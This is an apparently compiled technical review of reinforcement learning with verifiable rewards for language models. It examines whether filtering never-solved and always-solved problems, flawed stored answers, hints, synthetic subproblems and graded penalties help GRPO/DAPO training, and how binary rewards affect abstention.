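The ablation by An and colleagues for Polaris gives the cleanest evidence on the easy end. They had noticed that a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved a lot on the DeepScaleR problems while one with 7 billion barely did. The larger model's average reward soon passed 0.7, a sign that the problems were too easy for it. They then trained the larger model on three versions of the dataset:

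| Training set | Problems removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 problems | None | Worse |
| 26,000 problems | Those solved 8 times in 8 | Best |
| 19,000 problems | Those solved 5 to 8 times in 8 | Worse |

An and colleagues plot the results as curves and don't give exact scores. The first two sets differ only in whether they include the always-solved problems, so removing those problems helped.

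All three sets include the never-solved problems, whose share grows as other problems are removed. If there were 5,000 of them, they would make up 13% of the full set, 19% of the middle one and 26% of the smallest. An and colleagues conclude that too many hard problems hold training back. But the smallest set also lacks about 7,000 problems that the model solved five to seven times in eight. Those can still produce mixed groups, so removing them may have caused the worse result. A fourth set, containing the 26,000 problems minus those solved 0 times in 8, would have directly tested the effect of removing never-solved problems.

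Zhang and Stratos always dropped the never-solved problems and varied how many easy ones they dropped. DAPO scored almost the same whether the trainer skipped only the always-solved problems (61.8%) or every problem solved more than half the time (61.5%). With their own method, which directly contrasts the best rollouts in a group with the rest, the stricter limit raised the average from 58.9% to 63.0%. The value of a filter therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the data.

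This reading assumes that the code counts correct answers, but the formula in the paper counts the rollouts that share the highest score in the group. Taken literally, the formula would give 100% to an all-wrong group with eight equal scores, and the trainer would permanently remove the problem as mastered.

Zhang and Stratos also permanently removed a problem once the model had solved it in at least seven of eight attempts, and found this sufficient in their setting. They don't report the instability that led the MiMo team to set up a pool of easy problems. *MiMo* gives no numbers for the instability or the improvement, so it is hard to say why the results differ, though the ReNCE run was short, at 50 rounds, and used a different algorithm. Neither result bears on never-solved problems, and the MiMo team had already removed the mathematics problems that stronger models couldn't solve.

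### Closer tests of the hard end

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* includes a run trained only on examples the model had failed. The task is to draw a box around the object in a photograph that fits a request, such as something to stand on. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The model was right 61.7% of the time before reinforcement learning and 60.8% after 500 steps on its failures, although the paper also gives 61.7% for the second figure. Training on randomly chosen examples reached 64.5%.

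Training on never-solved problems alone brought no improvement, but few recipes would do that. In practice they are mixed with other problems, and the question is whether to remove them. The developers' final selection removed examples with no correct rollout in eight, and it gave the best result of the five selections they tried. But it also set the ratio of hard, medium and easy examples to 1:6:3, so the improvement could have come from the new proportions.

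The result is harder to apply to mathematics because the reward gives partial credit for overlap. A box that covers a third of the object scores higher than one that misses it, even though both count as wrong. An all-wrong group can therefore still change the model, which it could not do with a binary reward. The developers excluded such groups partly to avoid misleading updates.

Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and test performance. They compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at a series of points during training. At each point, they recorded this share and divided each version's test score by the better of the two scores.

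We would expect a strong correlation even if all-wrong groups did no harm, because a better model solves more of both its training problems and the test problems. Dividing by the better score removes the general improvement over time, which leaves mainly the difference between the two versions. Successive points in the same run are also similar, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent points would. Neither version tests what happens when a trainer drops the all-wrong groups. In the same paper's comparison of DAPO with GRPO, DAPO had slightly more all-wrong problems and slightly better scores.

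### Hard problems that the model sometimes solves

A trainer that drops never-solved problems still has to decide how hard the remaining ones should be. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, with eight rollouts per problem and three runs of each method. Some runs used only problems whose current pass rate fell in a chosen band. The staged runs moved from easier to harder bands as progress levelled off.

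| Training method | Problems solved 0 times in 8 | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | Kept | 64.44% |
| All problems, in a fixed order from easy to hard | Kept | 65.22% |
| Only problems solved 3 to 5 times in 8 | Skipped | 64.49% |
| Staged, up to problems solved 2 to 4 times in 8 | Skipped | 65.91% |
| Staged, then 100 more updates on problems solved 1 to 3 times in 8 | Skipped | 64.05% |

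Training only on medium-difficulty problems gave almost the same accuracy as using no filter. Ordering the problems without removing any did better. The staged method did best, but it beat the fixed order by only 0.7 points, and its three runs differed by up to 1.4 points. The comparison slightly favors the other three methods, because their scores are each run's best on the test set, while Li and colleagues chose the staged model without looking at the test set.

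The last stage lowered accuracy in all three runs, by 1.9 points on average. Its problems were hard, but the model had solved each at least once in the current group, so every group produced an update. GRPO reinforces a lone success especially strongly, and these results suggest that strong updates aren't always useful. A control run with 100 more updates on the previous band would show how much of the drop came from the problems' difficulty rather than from longer training.

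All five bands leave out problems solved 0 times in 8, so the study doesn't test whether to keep them. But its results make it less likely that never-solved problems alone caused Polaris's poor result with 19,000 problems, because too many hard problems can hurt training even when the model occasionally solves them.

### Predicting difficulty before generating

To avoid generating the rollouts that dynamic sampling throws away, the trainer has to guess a problem's difficulty in advance.

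The simplest estimate of a problem's current pass rate is its pass rate before training. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring 1,495 problems repeatedly during a run, with 32 rollouts each time. The problems' ranking stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last measurements. But the average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%, and of the 270 problems that started in the medium band, only 56 were still in it at the end. An early measurement is therefore better for ranking problems than for deciding which to delete.

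They also report that 53% of the problems changed direction at least once, getting easier and then harder or the reverse, by at least 12.5 percentage points each way. Much of that may be measurement noise. For a problem with a true pass rate of 50%, two measurements with 32 rollouts each differ by about 12.5 points from chance alone. With a threshold of 25 points, only 5% changed direction.

A trainer can also filter problems by their latest results. MiMo's pool and the permanent removal in ReNCE both assume that a problem the model has just solved on every attempt will stay solved. If that assumption is wrong, the model misses some practice on a problem it could recently solve. Assuming that a failed problem will stay unsolved is riskier, because a model that is still improving may be about to solve it for the first time.

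Another approach is to try each problem a few times first. Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, uses half of its 16 rollouts per problem as a trial. It uses the rest mainly on problems with no success so far, two rollouts at a time, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. It keeps only about 4.6 rollouts per problem for the update. On the smaller mathematics model, each step took 19.1 minutes, compared with 26.1 for DAPO and 34.3 for GRPO, and accuracy was 34.5%, not significantly different from that of either method. Giving GRPO eight rollouts per problem took 23.7 minutes per step and lowered its accuracy to 32.1%.

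AERO generated as many rollouts as the other methods, so its savings came from smaller updates. It is still a useful comparison for filtering because it was faster than DAPO even though it did extra work on the problems DAPO skips.

A trainer that used the trial to drop problems would also save generation, but it would lose more of the hard problems, and the shorter the trial, the more it would lose. If it stopped after four wrong rollouts, it would save 12 of 16 rollouts on a problem that the model can never solve. But if the model's true chance of success is 10% per rollout, the trainer would drop the problem 66% of the time, whereas a full group of 16 rollouts would all fail only 19% of the time.

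## What is left in the training data after never-solved problems are removed?

The model has solved each remaining problem at least once in the attempts the developer ran, but it may still fail many of them most of the time. The filter also removes problems that the model can sometimes solve but failed in all of those attempts, along with a good many whose stored answer or test is wrong.

### How often a solvable problem shows no success

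If the model solves a problem with probability p, each rollout fails with probability 1 − p. The rollouts are independent, because the same version of the model writes each one without seeing the others. The chance that all G of them fail is therefore

$$P(\text{no success in } G \text{ rollouts}) = (1-p)^G$$

| True success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
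| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |

With eight rollouts, a filter discards two thirds of the problems that the model solves one time in twenty. (*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a loss of 19% for problems solved one time in ten, which is the value for sixteen rollouts.) Using 64 rollouts nearly eliminates these losses, but it takes eight times as much compute and still discards half of the problems solved one time in a hundred.

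The filter also makes the opposite mistake of keeping some problems the model almost never solves. Out of 1,000 problems with a success rate of 1%, a filter using eight rollouts per problem would discard about 923 and keep 77. The model would fail 99% of further attempts at those 77, but most of them would have a measured pass rate of one in eight.

### Two meanings of competence

The remaining problems are within the model's competence if competence means finding a solution at least once in G attempts, which is what pass@G measures. The filter more or less guarantees this because it removes problems the model never solved. It doesn't guarantee that the model will probably be right on a single attempt. DAPO trains on a problem even if only one of 16 rollouts is correct, so the model may have just failed it 15 times.

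Among groups that pass an online filter, the hardest problems also look easier than they are. If a problem's true pass rate p is 1%, groups of 16 with at least one success have an average pass rate of 0.01 / 0.149, or about 6.7%.

Problems that the model usually fails can make up much of a filtered set. In their audit of SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues built a training set of 512 coding tasks that excluded never-solved and always-solved tasks. Their model still failed 43% of its attempts on this set before training, and every attempt failed in 8.3% of the groups during training. INTELLECT-2 filters more strictly, keeping only problems solved one to four times in eight, so its starting model failed at least half of its attempts on every problem kept.

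The assumption therefore holds for problems with p near zero, almost all of which the filter removes, but it fails if competence means getting a single attempt right.

A recorded success may also be a lucky guess, which is why the Kimi k1.5 developers removed guessable questions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), describes a geometry problem that should have required reasoning about parallel lines and a right angle. The model wrote only the answer, 40, and earned the full reward.

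### Discarded problems that the model can solve

The formula gives the chance of discarding a problem of known difficulty, but the share of discarded problems that are solvable also depends on how many problems there are at each level of difficulty. Real collections are unevenly distributed across these levels. When An and colleagues tested models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, the models solved most problems in either 0 of 8 or 8 of 8 attempts. The problems discarded from such a collection may include many with p very close to zero.

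Models can solve many of these problems when given more attempts. Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on part of Open-R1, a public set of mathematics problems. It solved 26.5% of them in a single attempt and 81.3% within 256. They conclude that groups of attempts that all fail are a "statistical artifact" of too few samples. That seems too strong, since nearly 19% of the problems stayed unsolved after 256 attempts. Their argument also relies on the fact that developers usually select training problems of moderate difficulty beforehand, so the conclusion applies less to an unfiltered collection.

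The test in *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) is cleaner because the researchers checked the stored answers first. They took high-school competition problems from DeepScaleR and DAPO's training set that a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed in all 16 attempts. From a random portion of these, they kept only those for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two much stronger models, reproduced the stored answer. Removing duplicates of standard test problems left 184.

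They then ran 1,024 attempts per problem with each of 21 models. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 85 of the 184 problems (46%) at least once and never solved the other 99. A more careful answer checker may account for some of those successes. Many of the other solved problems probably have very low success rates. A problem with a 0.1% success rate has a 64% chance of being solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, but it would rarely produce an update in training.

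Researchers commonly use eleven of the 21 models as starting points for training, and all eleven failed to solve the same 41 problems. GPT-5 rated how hard people would find each problem, and none of the 41 scored above 6.5 out of 10. Problems that a small model never solves are therefore not necessarily ones that people would find very hard.

### Training only on problems unsolved in eight attempts

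Training on the discarded problems might help if some of them are solvable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). They started from the known problem that reinforcement learning raises accuracy on a single attempt but often lowers pass@k for large k. In their run, continuing from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average accuracy on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

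Their explanation follows from the formula for pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small increase in p raises it by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times that increase. For k = 256 and p = 1/8, this factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, because pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Chen and colleagues call further updates on such a problem overtraining. These updates can make the model more reliable, but they can't add the problem to the set it solves within 256 attempts, and they concentrate the model on the solutions it already prefers. Only problems with no success in eight still have room to improve by this measure.

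The argument depends on a problem solved once in eight attempts having a true pass rate, p, of 1/8. But if p is 0.5%, a group of eight attempts still contains a success about 4% of the time, and pass@256 is only 72%, which leaves some room for improvement.

Chen and colleagues also warn that the 0/8 group includes problems the model can sometimes solve. If the model's pass rate on a problem is about 1.8%, it has a 99% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts, but eight rollouts will all fail 87% of the time.

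One experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems. Each run updated the model using only groups with 0, 1, 4 or 8 correct rollouts out of eight. Training on the 0/8 groups raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on both benchmarks tested. Training on groups with more successes tended to lower it, with larger drops as the number of successes rose.

Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and didn't subtract the group's mean, so training on an all-wrong group made all eight of its answers less likely. GRPO subtracts the mean, so the model would have learned nothing from these groups. The benefit depended on changing how the reward becomes an update as well as on which problems the model trained on, so it doesn't show that GRPO or DAPO would gain by keeping all-wrong groups. Each result also comes from a single run.

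The method they built on this result gives about two thirds of the weight to 0/8 groups, a quarter to 1/8 groups and none to groups with four or more successes. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% (three more problems solved), while GRPO lowered it to 46.7% (two fewer). On the much larger OlympiadBench, pass@256 stayed at 78.5%, but the model was less reliable on a single attempt, where its accuracy reached only 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

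### Wrong answers and flawed questions in the discarded pile

Some problems go unsolved because no correct answer can earn the reward. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives examples from public mathematics collections, including "Which number is greater than 0.7" with no numbers to choose from. The right response would be to point out that the options are missing.

In other cases the question is fine but the stored answer is wrong. One problem in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* is to find how much a man spent in total on pills over 14 days. The model calculates $41 a day and answers $574, which is correct, but the stored answer is 41. The checker can also be faulty. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found checkers that read only the first boxed answer, even if the model later corrected it, and others that rejected "5, 3, 4" because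 the stored answer was "3, 4, 5".

Several teams have measured how common such flaws are among problems that models fail:

| Problems checked | Share flawed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym coding tasks that a model failed eight times in eight | 74% | 20% of tasks it sometimes solved |
| Image questions that a model answered wrongly | 37% | 17% in a broader sample |
| University mathematics questions that o1-mini answered wrongly | 8% | about 3% of the whole benchmark |
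| Physics answers on which two models agreed with each other but not with the stored answer | 4% | – |

The image figures come from *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026). They aren't strictly comparable, because the 17% counts every disagreement between the author's answers and the stored labels. The mathematics figure follows from *UGMathBench* (2025), which reports 19 bad questions in a sample where o1-mini gave 231 wrong answers. No model can solve the bad questions, so all 19 must be among the 231. The physics figure, from *Physics* (2025), is 6 confirmed errors in 157 answers. This rate is low because the developers had already audited the benchmark once.

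In the three comparisons, flaws were two to four times as common among failures as elsewhere. The absolute rates vary too much to use 74% as a general estimate.

None of the four rates is for never-solved problems in a mathematics training set, which is what most of the recipes filter. The closest evidence is from a manual inspection of one mathematics training set. *RREDCoT* (2026) gives the error rate in that set as "15", presumably per cent, and reports wrong answers for almost all the questions that looked easy but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution.

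The SWE-Gym result has the best support because human annotators separately found a similar contrast, with flaws in 61% of never-solved tasks and 21% of sometimes-solved ones. Zhang and colleagues also gave the model 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at the never-solved tasks in the wider pool from which they drew their training set. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those the model then solved. Given the overall rate of 71% in that pool, these figures imply that the model solved a little under a fifth of the tasks in the extra attempts.

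### Flawed problems that pass the filter

Removing never-solved problems removes many flawed ones, but these did little harm, because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update. In the SWE-Gym training set, the filter would discard 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the groups that trained the model on flawed tasks. The other groups came from tasks that the model sometimes solved despite the faulty test.

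One such task is to add a warning when a program uses an outdated feature. The task doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires one exact sentence. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. Two happened to use that sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO then reinforced the exact phrase. Judged only by its pass rate of 2 in 8, the task seems ideal for training, so a pass-rate filter would keep it even though it rewards the wrong thing.

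Zhang and colleagues compared the effects on training. They replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set with tasks the model sometimes solved, and separately built an audited set of the same size that kept 77 never-solved tasks, all of them judged sound. The scores are averages over three runs on two tests of software repair:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
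| No training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The filter raised one score and lowered the other, both within the variation between runs. This test of removing never-solved problems, which is more direct than most, therefore found no clear benefit or harm. The audited set did better on both tests. Its never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups that produced an update, compared with 2.6% in the original set, so sound tasks that the model had failed eight times became useful. The audit also removed flawed tasks of middling difficulty, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of auditing the never-solved tasks.

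For mathematics, by contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that two models did better when trained without the problems they had failed in all eight attempts than when trained on the full set. The paper's explanation is that rare successes on hard problems often come from shortcuts, which GRPO then reinforces strongly. Some of the gain may instead come from having more groups in each batch that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

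### How the mix changes during training

As the model improves, problems that were hard for it become easy. In the run by Chen and colleagues, the share of problems solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64% over 20 epochs. An and colleagues saw the same shift in both Polaris models, whose training sets began with mostly hard problems and ended with mostly easy ones.

A problem that seemed unsolvable at the start can therefore become useful. Suppose its success rate rises from 1% to 10% during training. Under DAPO, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains a success rises from 15% to 81%, and the problem begins to contribute regularly to updates. An offline filter using eight rollouts before training would most likely have discarded it permanently.

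The model doesn't train on discarded problems, so, as with test problems, it can get better at them only by practicing on others. Chen and colleagues tracked 265 test problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. After two epochs it solved 70 of them at least once in 256 new attempts, but after 20 epochs it solved only 38. Luck explains some of the 70. The model solved 43 of them only once, and if a problem's success rate hadn't changed, a single success would be just as likely to fall in the second set of attempts as in the first. Only three were solved five or more times, which would be hard to explain by chance.

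The model can also stop solving problems it once solved. Of 711 test problems that it had solved at least once before training, it failed 152 in all 256 attempts at the end of training. If this happens to a training problem, DAPO stops using it and resumes if the model starts solving it again. An offline filter keeps the problem in the training set because of its old pass rate, so it uses rollouts without producing updates.

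In exchange for its flexibility, DAPO wastes another 16 rollouts each time it draws a problem that can never yield a reward, such as one with a wrong stored answer that the model never gives.

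## Can never-solved problems be made useful for learning to solve?

Many never-solved problems can be made useful, but the methods require extra rollouts, a written solution, newly written problems or a change to how the algorithm treats wrong answers. The gains are mostly moderate, and models fail to learn some problems even after finding a correct answer.

### More attempts

Reinforce-Ada, the method developed by Xiong and colleagues, spends more rollouts on harder problems. Its most accurate version samples in rounds:

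1. The model makes several attempts at every problem that is still open.
2. The trainer closes a problem once it has enough correct and enough wrong rollouts, or once it reaches a limit of 32.
3. It picks four rollouts per problem for the update, two correct and two wrong if possible, and compares their rewards with the average of all the rollouts it collected.

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 4% with four attempts and 28% with 32.

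A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.6% on mathematics tests. GRPO reached 45.3% with four rollouts per problem and 47.3% with 16. Each step took 2.8 times as long as with four-rollout GRPO, or 1.6 times as long for a 7-billion-parameter model.

These runs provide little evidence about never-solved problems, because Xiong and colleagues first removed every problem that the untrained model failed in all 16 attempts. For a harder training set, they kept only problems it had solved once or twice in 16. When they retested the model on 5,000 of those, it failed every attempt on 984. After training, accuracy on the 984 was 36.7% with Reinforce-Ada, 34.9% with DAPO and 34.1% with GRPO. A filter based on the second test would have removed all 984 problems, but the model learned to solve many of them through ordinary training.

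### Part of a solution as a hint

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studied problems that models rarely learn to solve through ordinary training. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on all 2,000, it still failed all eight new attempts on more than 75% of the 147. Nearly all the progress came in the first 400 steps.

Zhu and Han then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write step-by-step solutions, and put the first part of each one in the prompt as a hint. Longer hints let the untrained model solve more of the 147 problems at least once in eight attempts:

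| Share of the solution shown | Problems solved at least once in 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

Hints turn many all-wrong groups into mixed ones, but the model must eventually solve problems without them. The trainer sets a maximum hint length for each problem, starting with the whole solution. At each visit to a problem, it picks a random length between zero and the maximum, and the model makes eight attempts with that hint. GRPO updates the model as usual. If at least half the attempts succeed, that length becomes the new maximum, which never increases. For a ten-step solution, the chance of getting no hint starts at 1 in 11 and rises to 1 in 4 once at least half the attempts succeed with a three-step hint. By the end of training, about 60% of visits included no hint.

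Zhu and Han dropped the 11 problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 couldn't solve and the eight longest of the rest, which left 128. Training with a curriculum on these alone averaged 47.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.3% for GRPO on all 2,000 problems. On 90 problems from the AIME competition, pass@256 was 57.8% before training, 60.0% after GRPO and 70.0% after the curriculum. Training the model to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2's full solutions averaged 39.8% on the nine benchmarks, so copying the stronger model doesn't explain the gain.

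The comparison still doesn't show that hard problems are better training material, because the GRPO run had no hints. Giving hints on a mixed set of problems would have separated the effect of hints from the effect of difficulty. The curriculum also used fewer problems but not less compute. Judging by its batch size, it visited each problem about 1,200 times, while GRPO visited each of its 2,000 problems about 77 times.

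### Why easy problems can get in the way

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler kind of hint. The researchers collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, failed in all 128 attempts. For each, they looked for the shortest opening of a known solution, such as one written by a person, that let the model succeed at least once. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings, and didn't change the length of any opening during training.

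The model often restates the hint in its working, which seems to help it later solve the problem without the hint. When Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat any of the hint, it solved more problems with hints but did worse without them.

They also varied how many easy problems they mixed in. The table shows accuracy on the hard problems in a single attempt, without hints. The untrained model scored 0.6%.

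| Training problems | GRPO | GRPO with POPE's hints |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% |

Training with GRPO only on problems that had gone unsolved in 128 attempts led to clear progress, but adding easy problems undid most of it. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already earn rewards. All problems share the same model weights, so updates from easy problems can make the model less likely to try the approaches that hard ones need.

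Another possible reason is that training includes hard problems less often when there are more easy ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the kind of easy problem also matters. In an experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than a closely related one did, although both were equally easy for the model. An earlier draft, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, reports that the share of problems unsolved in 16 attempts fell and then rose during an ordinary training run.

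The table shows accuracy on the training problems, so some of the gain may be memorization. On two competitions outside the training set, adding hints to the largest mix raised accuracy from 37.0% to 40.5% (HMMT 2025) and from 61.9% to 62.0% (AIME 2025). The easy problems made a much larger difference on AIME, where GRPO on hard problems alone reached only 49.6%. A developer who keeps never-solved problems in an ordinary mix may therefore gain little from them, but removing the easy problems to gain more could lower test scores.

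Qu and colleagues expect hints to be insufficient when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that needs only the final answer. The method adjusts the model's internal representation of a failed attempt to make the correct answer more likely, lets the model continue from there, and trains on the result if it is correct.

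### New problems built from hard ones

Developers can also leave the hard problem out of training and use it as a template for new ones. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) first tested whether seeing part of a problem solved would help a model solve the whole. They took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, had failed on every attempt. For each problem, they showed the model one easier subproblem with a worked solution, after checking that this didn't reveal the original's solution. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%.

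Their method builds training problems in four stages:

1. A stronger model solves the hard problem and splits it into up to three easier subproblems, which it can split again.
2. The developers keep a split only if seeing the worked subproblems helps at least one weaker model solve the larger problem.
3. The stronger model writes new, harder versions of the smallest subproblems and combines them into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
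4. The developers keep the new problem if the model being trained solves it in one to seven of eight attempts, with at least one correct solution inside the length limit.

This method produced at least one usable new problem for 74.7% of about 1,250 problems that had not been solved in eight attempts. Simply asking the stronger model for variations did so for 43.8%.

Training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%. Training on existing problems that it sometimes solved raised it to 67.0%, so ordinary filtering achieved about two thirds of the gain. These training sets differed in size, but with equal numbers of problems, training on the new ones still gave better results than training on the originals they came from (69.2% versus 65.3% on four benchmarks).

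The improvement partly carried over to the roughly 1,250 original hard problems. With eight fresh attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 9.5% and the trained model solved 25.0%. Training on the simple variations did nearly as well, at 23.2%.

### Graded penalties for wrong answers

NAPO (Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization) needs no extra rollouts or solutions. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed that the model was more uncertain about its next token near the start of wrong rollouts on problems it soon solved than on problems it kept failing.

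NAPO gives each rollout in an all-wrong group a score d, which is the average uncertainty over the first 20% of its tokens divided by the average over all of them. It then sets the advantage to

$$A_i = -\frac{d_i - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

If three rollouts score 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, their advantages are 0, −0.5 and −1. Mixed groups keep their usual GRPO advantages.

Failures that resemble those on nearly solvable problems get the heaviest penalties. The reasoning is that a penalty has more effect where the model is uncertain than where it is nearly certain, because an uncertain model has plausible alternative approaches that the penalty can push it toward.

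With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NAPO raised pass@256 from 70.0% under GRPO to 80.0% on AIME 2024 (three more problems solved), and from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 (two more). Pass@256 didn't change on AMC 2023, an easier competition, and single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 13.5% to 12.2%. Results on a Llama model were mixed.

The grading matters a great deal. When Zhu and colleagues instead gave every rollout in an all-wrong group an advantage of −0.1, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 was 20 points lower than with NAPO and far lower than with plain GRPO. Equal penalties did raise pass@256 in the experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, but that run left out mixed groups. These comparisons rest on single training runs, so it is too early to say when equal penalties help.

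### Problems that resist learning after a success

Most of these methods aim to produce a first correct rollout, assuming GRPO can then reinforce it. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that this assumption often fails. They trained three small models using GRPO with dynamic sampling and tracked the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model found at least one correct answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end.

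| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, because a problem counts as learned or unlearnable only if all three training runs agreed. Among the problems with a correct rollout, roughly half were unlearnable.

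The unlearnable problems still lagged behind even when Chen, He and Zhao made sure that each group of eight rollouts contained exactly one correct one, reusing stored correct rollouts where necessary, as Polaris does with its buffer. Groups of 64 rollouts didn't close the gap, and neither did imitating correct solutions from another model.

One likely reason is that many of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. In one example, the model was asked for the volume of a solid, mistook the solid for a square, and reached the right answer of 32 through a series of errors. Reinforcing such a rollout teaches the model little that it can use on other problems. The updates from correct rollouts on unlearnable problems also pointed in different directions from the updates on other problems, so progress on those other problems was less likely to help with the unlearnable ones.

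Chen, He and Zhao also tried generated subproblems. Their models learned these easily but barely improved on the original problems, a weaker result than Lu and colleagues got. Chen, He and Zhao used much smaller models, with at most 3 billion parameters, and problems that earlier training had failed to teach. Fewer problems may be unlearnable for larger models.

### Teaching to solve or teaching to decline

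All these methods treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A developer could instead use never-solved problems to teach a model to decline, by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. In a group with no correct rollout, declining would then earn the highest reward, so GRPO would make it more likely.

The two aims conflict because a model that declines without trying can't discover a solution. If its chance of success is 5% per attempt, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it declines in 12 of the 16 rollouts, the other four have a 19% chance. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since none of these studies measured whether learning to decline reduces exploration. The loss would be smaller if the model worked through each problem before deciding whether to answer, but it would probably still withhold some correct answers it was unsure of.

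What a model should learn from a problem depends on why it fails. When a question lacks a necessary fact, the model should learn to decline, because more attempts and hints won't help. For a sound problem, the choice also depends on how soon the model could learn to solve it. Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 problems 64 times each, but after ordinary training it solved nearly a quarter of them within eight attempts. Training it to decline all 147 from the start might have prevented some of that progress.

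## Does the filter stop a model from learning to decline?

Under a binary reward, the filter probably makes little difference to whether a model learns to decline. Such a reward gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer, so the model would not be rewarded for declining even if it trained on the problems it never solves. This is true even though those are the problems it ought to decline, and discarding them leaves only problems where trying can be rewarded. Models also stop declining in training runs that use no filter.

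### What "I don't know" earns under a binary reward

A model that attempts a problem receives an average reward of p, its probability of being right, while a model that declines receives 0. Attempting therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero, even at 1%, just as guessing raises the expected score in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. When p is zero the two choices tie, so declining is never better. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Knowing When to Quit* about standard training for reasoning, which treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equal failures.

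A model trained with GRPO and a binary reward learns nothing from a group with no correct rollout, because every rollout gets the same reward. This includes a group of seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", so the model becomes neither more nor less likely to decline, whether the trainer keeps the group or drops it. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem and reports that abstention vanished early in a run with a binary reward.

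Now suppose the group contains two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". With two successes in eight, every other rollout has an advantage of −0.58, so GRPO penalizes the abstention exactly like a wrong answer. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* has a shortcut for the correct rollouts that makes the reason easy to see. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives their advantage as

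$$\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$$

where n⁺ is the number of correct rollouts and n⁻ the number of all others. Here that is √(6/2) = 1.73. The other six get −√(2/6) = −0.58, and the formula has no separate place for an abstention.

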